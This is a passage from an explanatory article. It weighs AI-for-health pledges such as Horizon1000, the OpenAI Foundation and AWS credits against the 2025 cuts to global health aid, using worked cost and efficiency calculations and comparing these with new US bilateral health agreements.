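In November, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, promised $100 million in cloud and AI credits to health nonprofits, government agencies and research institutions. *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenyan providers are among the participants. The credits help organizations that already pay to host a digital record system, but like OpenAI's donated model access, they can't be used to pay nurses.

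The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. Gates said in Davos that its stake in OpenAI was worth almost as much as the $200 billion his own foundation plans to spend by 2045.

So far, the OpenAI Foundation's main health programs support research. The foundation began with Alzheimer's disease in April 2026 and in September added more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere can use, as *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains. One project will collect data on how the body absorbs drugs, another will try to publish the records of failed drug programs, and a third will support personalized cancer vaccines. This research may eventually help patients in Africa, but it will not provide clinics there with tools or nurses by 2028.

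### How large is the gap?

IHME estimated total health aid in 2024 at about $49.6 billion, and later estimated a 26.9% fall for 2025. Together, these figures imply a loss of roughly $13.3 billion a year, leaving about $36.3 billion. The calculation is rough because it combines two rounds of IHME's estimates. The table compares the loss with the AI commitments, assuming Horizon1000 spends its money over three years.

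| Commitment | Average per year | Share of the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon1000, $50 million | $17 million | 0.13% |
| Health part of the AI plan, $400 million | $200 million | 1.5% |
| Entire AI plan, $1 billion | $500 million | 3.8% |

Even if the foundation gave the whole $1 billion directly to clinics instead of spending it on AI, the money would replace less than 4% of the lost aid each year. Suzman called the plan a "tiny proportion" of what the largest technology companies spend on their commercial products.

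The loss could change from year to year. For fiscal year 2026, the US Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health, though the Trump administration had requested only $3.8 billion. The approved amount is much closer to earlier US budgets than the 2025 cuts might suggest. But in 2025 the administration withheld or canceled money that Congress had already approved, so the budget alone doesn't show how much will reach patients.

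### Making the remaining money go further

AI could still help offset the cuts if it allowed clinics to treat more patients with the money they have left. The efficiency gain needed to restore the old level of care is larger than the cut itself:

gain needed = share cut ÷ (1 − share cut)

After a cut of 26.9%, each remaining dollar would have to buy about 37% more care than before (0.269 ÷ 0.731) to make up for the loss. A program that relied entirely on US money and lost 67% of it would have to get about three times as much from every dollar.

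AI would have to achieve this by saving on only some of a clinic's costs. Note-taking software can save a nurse's time, but it doesn't make a malaria tablet cheaper. The overall saving is therefore:

share of total cost saved = staff's share of the cost × share of staff time saved

Suppose a group of clinics has $1 million a year and handles 100,000 visits at $10 each. Staff cost $4 per visit, medicines and tests $4, and buildings, power and transport $2. Then the budget falls by 27%, to $730,000.

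| Situation | Cost per visit | Visits the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $10.00 | 100,000 |
| After the cut, without AI | $10.00 | 73,000 |
| After the cut, AI saves a fifth of staff time | $9.20 | 79,300 |
| After the cut, AI saves half of staff time | $8.00 | 91,300 |

If AI made visits twice as fast, as Gates hopes, these clinics would recover about two-thirds of the lost visits. To return to the original 100,000, they would need to cut staff costs from $4 to $1.30 per visit, so each worker would have to see about three times as many patients. The example also assumes the software is free.

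The result depends heavily on the assumed share of a visit's cost that goes to staff. If that share were 70% instead of 40%, saving half of staff time would more than make up for the cut. The break-even share is 54%. AI is therefore most likely to offset cuts in programs that mainly pay for people's time, such as counseling or health advice, and least likely to do so in programs that mainly buy drugs.

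No trial in these clinics has shown savings close to the 27% per visit that they need. AI Consult didn't shorten visits in either the 2025 error study or the later trial. In the trial, the saving on antibiotics exceeded the cost of the model by about 11 cents per patient, not counting other software costs. That would be about 1% of the cost of a visit in the example above. Note-taking software might save more.

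Saved time also doesn't automatically turn into money. If a government pays the nurses and a foreign donor used to buy the medicines, faster visits give the nurses spare time but don't replace the missing medicines. The clinic could use that time to see more patients, but it would then need more medicine.

### Medicines, vaccines and salaries

Much of the lost aid paid for things that have no digital substitute. People with HIV have to take medicine regularly to keep the virus under control. An app can remind them to take it, and a forecast can help a clinic order enough, but someone has to pay for the tablets. Software can find children who have missed a measles vaccination, but each child still needs a dose that has been kept cold and a health worker to inject it.

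Medicine shortages reduce the value of better advice. Suppose a clinic diagnoses 60% of its patients correctly and has the right medicine for 80%. If the two are unrelated, 48% of patients get both the right diagnosis and the right medicine. If aid cuts leave the clinic with the right medicine for only 60% of patients, that share falls to 36%.

An AI tool as effective as AI Consult was in the error study might raise correct diagnoses by 5.5 percentage points. The share of patients treated properly would then rise to about 39%, recovering a quarter of the loss. To return to 48%, the clinic would have to diagnose 80% of patients correctly. It could not reach 48% even with perfect diagnosis if it had medicine for fewer than 48% of its patients.

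The same problem affects other technology. Rinaldi described drones in Rwanda that deliver blood within minutes to places hours from a hospital by road. The drones need clinics to deliver to, and aid cuts are pushing some rural clinics toward closure. Elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, satellite images show that some villages went dark after USAID's funding ended, and an AI tool in such a place would lose its electricity too.

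AI comes closest to making up for lost salary funding, because it can do part of a health worker's job. A tool that answers patients' simple questions at home could save a nurse some visits. But it can't deliver a baby, take blood or clean a wound, and a clinic that loses its only nurse has nobody to act on the software's advice. AI can help both rich and poor clinics get more done with the staff they have.

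### What Gates, Sands and Suzman each claim

Gates has been the most optimistic of the three. He told Reuters in January that AI could help the world "get back on track." A reader could easily take this to mean that software would replace the missing money, though he didn't claim that. His statement is most plausible as a long-term prediction. If AI leads to a cheaper malaria vaccine or a faster tuberculosis test, every dollar of health aid will achieve more, though probably not in time to help patients who lost their treatment in 2025.

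Peter Sands of the Global Fund made a more limited argument. He said in Davos that less aid and heavy debts force donors and governments to make hard choices, and that AI might "change the equation a bit." He hoped for "quantum leaps" in efficiency. His best evidence is the tuberculosis screening in refugee camps, where the software did a job that nobody would otherwise have done. Such gains can be very large, but they are easier to get from a tool with one narrow task than from a general assistant in a clinic that already has clinicians.

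Sands also pointed out that technology companies may hire away the people health services have trained to use AI, a loss that efficiency estimates tend to omit.

Suzman called 2025 the most disruptive year of the century for global health and development in an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson, *How the Gates Foundation’s CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*. He told Rinaldi that AI should add to conventional funding for health and education, not replace it, and this view fits the numbers best. His caution is more credible because he runs the organization paying for much of this work and would benefit from a bolder claim. He also said the foundation was still pressing Congress and the Trump administration to lead on foreign aid, and that there was "still a case to be made."

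The three positions are compatible if Gates is talking about the long run. AI may make health care cheaper or better, and the foundation can reasonably pay to find out. But a government that cut its health aid because it expected AI to fill the gap would be relying on savings that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### What governments have put in place

The United States has replaced part of its aid system with direct agreements between governments. The State Department set out the approach in its America First Global Health Strategy in September 2025, and Kenya signed the first five-year agreement that December. Rwanda and Nigeria signed their own within weeks. The table shows the amounts the State Department announced.

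| Country | Planned US money over five years | US average per year | Extra health spending promised by the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Up to $1.6 billion | $320 million | $850 million |
| Nigeria | About $2.1 billion | $420 million | About $3 billion |
| Rwanda | Up to $158 million | $32 million | $70 million |

South Africa, the other country Gates named for Horizon1000, was not among the early signatories.

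Even Rwanda's agreement, by far the smallest of these, would bring in almost twice as much US money each year as Horizon1000 would spend in an average year across all its countries. The agreements also cover things software can't provide. The strategy promised to keep paying for medicines, tests and frontline health workers at first, then shift more of the cost to the countries.

The United States was already a major health donor in all three countries, and the agreements preserve some of that support on new terms rather than replacing the aid that was lost. The US share depends on future budgets. The agreements also require countries to share health data, a requirement that Kenya's High Court suspended.

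The Trump administration has also shown some interest in technology, especially when American companies benefit. In 2025 the State Department announced a partnership with Zipline, the US company that operates Rwanda's delivery drones, to carry medical supplies in several African countries. The partnership is worth $150 million, three times the Horizon1000 commitment.

African governments are supposed to cover a growing share of the costs. Nigeria had already added about $200 million to its 2025 health budget in response to the US cuts. Its new promise of about $3 billion over five years is far more ambitious, and heavy debt payments will make it difficult to keep. A 5% shortfall would be $150 million, three times what the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed to Horizon1000 in all countries.
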